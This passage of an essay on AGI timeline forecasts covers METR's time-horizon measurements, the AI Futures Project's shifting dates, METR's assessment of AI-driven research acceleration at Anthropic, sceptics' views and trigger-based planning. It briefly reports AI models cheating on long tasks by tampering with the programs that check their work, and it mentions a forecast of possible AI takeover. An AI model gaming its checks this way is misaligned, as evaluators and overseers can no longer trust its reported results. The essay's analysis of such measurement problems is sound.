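The obvious objection is that the formula would give the same answer for any project people had failed at for 70 years, including an impossible one. It leaves out everything people have learned about how AI works, and Davidson meant it as a starting point to which others would add that evidence. Still, someone who claims to know nothing about the timing can't dismiss AGI within twenty years as too unlikely to think about, since even the cautious setting gives it a one-in-twenty chance. Anyone who is confident of AGI by 2030 needs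 strong evidence from somewhere else.

### METR's time horizons

Much of that evidence now comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then see which ones an AI model can complete. Models do worse on tasks that take people longer. The researchers fit a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. This length is measured in human working time, so the model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person hours.

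This puts weak and strong models on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test suits both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and a 2025 model that writes complex programs. METR therefore combined several sets of tasks. Some tasks take a person a few seconds, and others take eight hours.

METR first found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found faster recent progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the new figures, puts the growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

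The horizon is much shorter when the model has to be more reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the horizon of the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success (with a plausible range of 5 to 61 hours) and about an hour and a half for 80%.

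The table below extends those two figures from March 2026 until they reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

| Success rate | If horizons double every 4 months | If they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Summer 2028 | Summer 2030 |
| 80% | Summer 2029 | Spring 2032 |

Cheating makes the recent figures less certain. A model sometimes gets its work marked as correct without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks it. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 such tasks and 8 of the passes were cheats. Its success rate is 50% if the cheats count as successes, 42% if they count as failures and 46% if the testers leave those runs out. The model reaches a 50% horizon at that length only if the cheats count as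 successes. But counting every cheat as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating.

Horizons also vary with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its author had expected a factor of four and described this as a key thing he had got wrong. He thought horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third of METR's. If METR's figure is 12 hours, that means about six working weeks on the easily checked tasks and about half a working day on the randomly chosen ones.

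Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that people were wrongly treating METR's graph as proof that AGI would arrive within five years. Its author thought METR's study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. A year-long horizon on software tasks would be remarkable, but it wouldn't show that a system could run a hospital ward or learn a trade.

### AI Futures' dates

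The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used METR's trend as the main input to its forecasts. It dates several milestones, and their differences matter when comparing its forecasts with others.

- **Automated coder:** a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
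- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

The group's dates moved later at the end of 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. The dates moved earlier again in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he had cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

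By August the group had grown less happy with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers, and assumed that the extra speed keeps doubling. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5, so the total would rise from 1.5 to 2, then 3, then 5.

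The largest change came in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, it estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

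Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. (The benchmark figure gives much the same answer, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

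| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained with each point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
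| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that better software alone sets off runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's main model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work down substantially. Eli Lifland's median estimate was previously about 2030. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

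The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it. If the company's true pace is 1.3 times the old one and AI causes 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is 1.24, which is much less surprising. Bot Mutiny's unsigned summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

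Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### People who expect slower progress

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new dates move in the right direction but go too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

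Others expect progress to slow. *METR Time Horizons* argues that it sped up partly because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever succeeds when a model practises tasks. Companies could expand this very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budget, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The post therefore expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, though its median estimate for AGI was still only three years away. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, but said that it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

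Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, disagrees on a more basic point. He has argued for years that language models can't reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because they learn mainly from text and lack a working model of the physical world. If he is right, AGI needs a different kind of system, and forecasters can't date it from a graph of language models' test scores. The AI Futures forecasters reply that an automated researcher could look for that system itself. Their reply depends on AI becoming good at choosing research directions, where success is hard to check.

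Gary Marcus called the story in *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", The Independent reported. But he has also made dated predictions, which can be proved wrong just as an enthusiast's can. In 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that by the end of 2027 AI would not manage at least eight of ten difficult tasks, including writing a prize-worthy book and making a Nobel-level discovery.

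### Who has changed their dates

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. In May that year he predicted they would arrive in five to twenty years, "but without much confidence".

Demis Hassabis has changed his AGI forecast several times in less than a year. Tom's Guide reports that in December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, and that in May 2026 he expected it in about 2030, or possibly sooner. In October he said two to three years. "It's soon," he told *WSJ Magazine*, adding "I'm updating nearer and nearer". The Free Press Journal notes that outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures, so exactly how his forecast changed is uncertain.

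In 2011 Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He gave the same date in 2023.

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | What is to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 30 to 50 years or more (before 2023) | 5 to 20 years (2023) | AI smarter than people |
| Hassabis | 5 to 10 years (December 2025) | 2 to 3 years (October 2026) | The full range of human cognitive abilities |
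| Legg | 50% by 2028 (2011) | 50% by 2028 (2023) | Human-level AI, able to do what people typically can |
| Kokotajlo | 50% before 2029 (August 2026) | Probably in 2027 (November 2026) | A superhuman AI researcher |
| Lifland | About 2030 (before METR's report) | 2027 (November 2026) | A superhuman AI researcher |

According to Mowshowitz, after METR's report the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. In the headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a Defense One report of 19 November, experts say superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". A forecaster who gives that a one in ten chance could still agree, because "as soon as" refers to the earliest plausible date, not the median.

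Readers made a similar mistake about *AI 2027*. In the comment thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of its authors explained that the scenario ran faster than the group's median forecasts but was close to most members' single most likely years. A commenter pointed out that building a scenario by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next tends to give a date that is too early. Suppose four steps must happen in sequence, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. The most likely length of each step is one year, which suggests a total of four years. But the chance that all four steps take one year is only 13%, and the average total is 7.2 years.

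### Evidence, incentives and definitions

New evidence explains at least the November changes. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest reason for theirs, and they had moved their dates later a year before, when progress seemed slow. The report surprised other specialists too. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because the companies had already been saying much the same thing. Either way, several forecasters changing their minds after reading one report is much weaker evidence than several reaching the same view separately.

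Incentives could push dates in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and rapid progress appeals to investors. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* described the sale as possibly the largest of its kind ever. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously. His choice of words is therefore a poor guide to how his estimate has changed, though the estimate itself may be sincere.

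However, hype alone doesn't explain the evidence about Anthropic. METR, which takes no payment from the companies it assesses, found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company can want investors to expect fast progress while wanting regulators and rivals to know less about it.

Looser definitions explain some of the gap between forecasters' dates but little of the recent change in them. A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't have to do physical work and might not be able to do a nurse's job, so predicting one by 2027 doesn't contradict the surveyed researchers' date of 2042 for HLMI. Hassabis's definition may have become easier to meet, since his later version doesn't mention physical intelligence. But Lifland's median moved by about three years while the milestone stayed the same.

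### Ranges, conditions and triggers

A forecaster can answer many of the objections by giving a wide range, stating the conditions the forecast depends on, and saying in advance what would change her mind. "A 10% chance by 2029, 50% by 2042 and 90% by 2100" is harder to mistake for knowledge than "2042", and a planner can still see from it that both early and late dates deserve some preparation.

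A forecast's conditions matter most when the forecaster is trying to change the outcome. The AI Futures group assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its dates, but is campaigning for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Someone could therefore think that the AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no slowdown, but that it probably won't once the chance of a slowdown is included. The difference between the 60% and the 10% is also an estimate of how much a slowdown would reduce the chance of arrival in 2027.

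Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for AGI as governments plan for wars and terrorist attacks, by preparing for plausible and serious cases without first agreeing on their odds. They want planners to choose observable events that would lead them to revise their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Governments can time safety rules according to what AI systems can do, and help for workers according to what happens to jobs. This approach partly accommodates McCarthy's position, because a government could prepare such a plan without anyone naming a year.

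Someone still has to judge whether a trigger has gone off. Anthropic set itself thresholds for how much AI speeds up its research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that in the coming weeks it would publish its own analysis of where it stands. If a company writes the threshold, holds the data and decides what outsiders may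 publish, the public may be unable to tell when a trigger has gone off.
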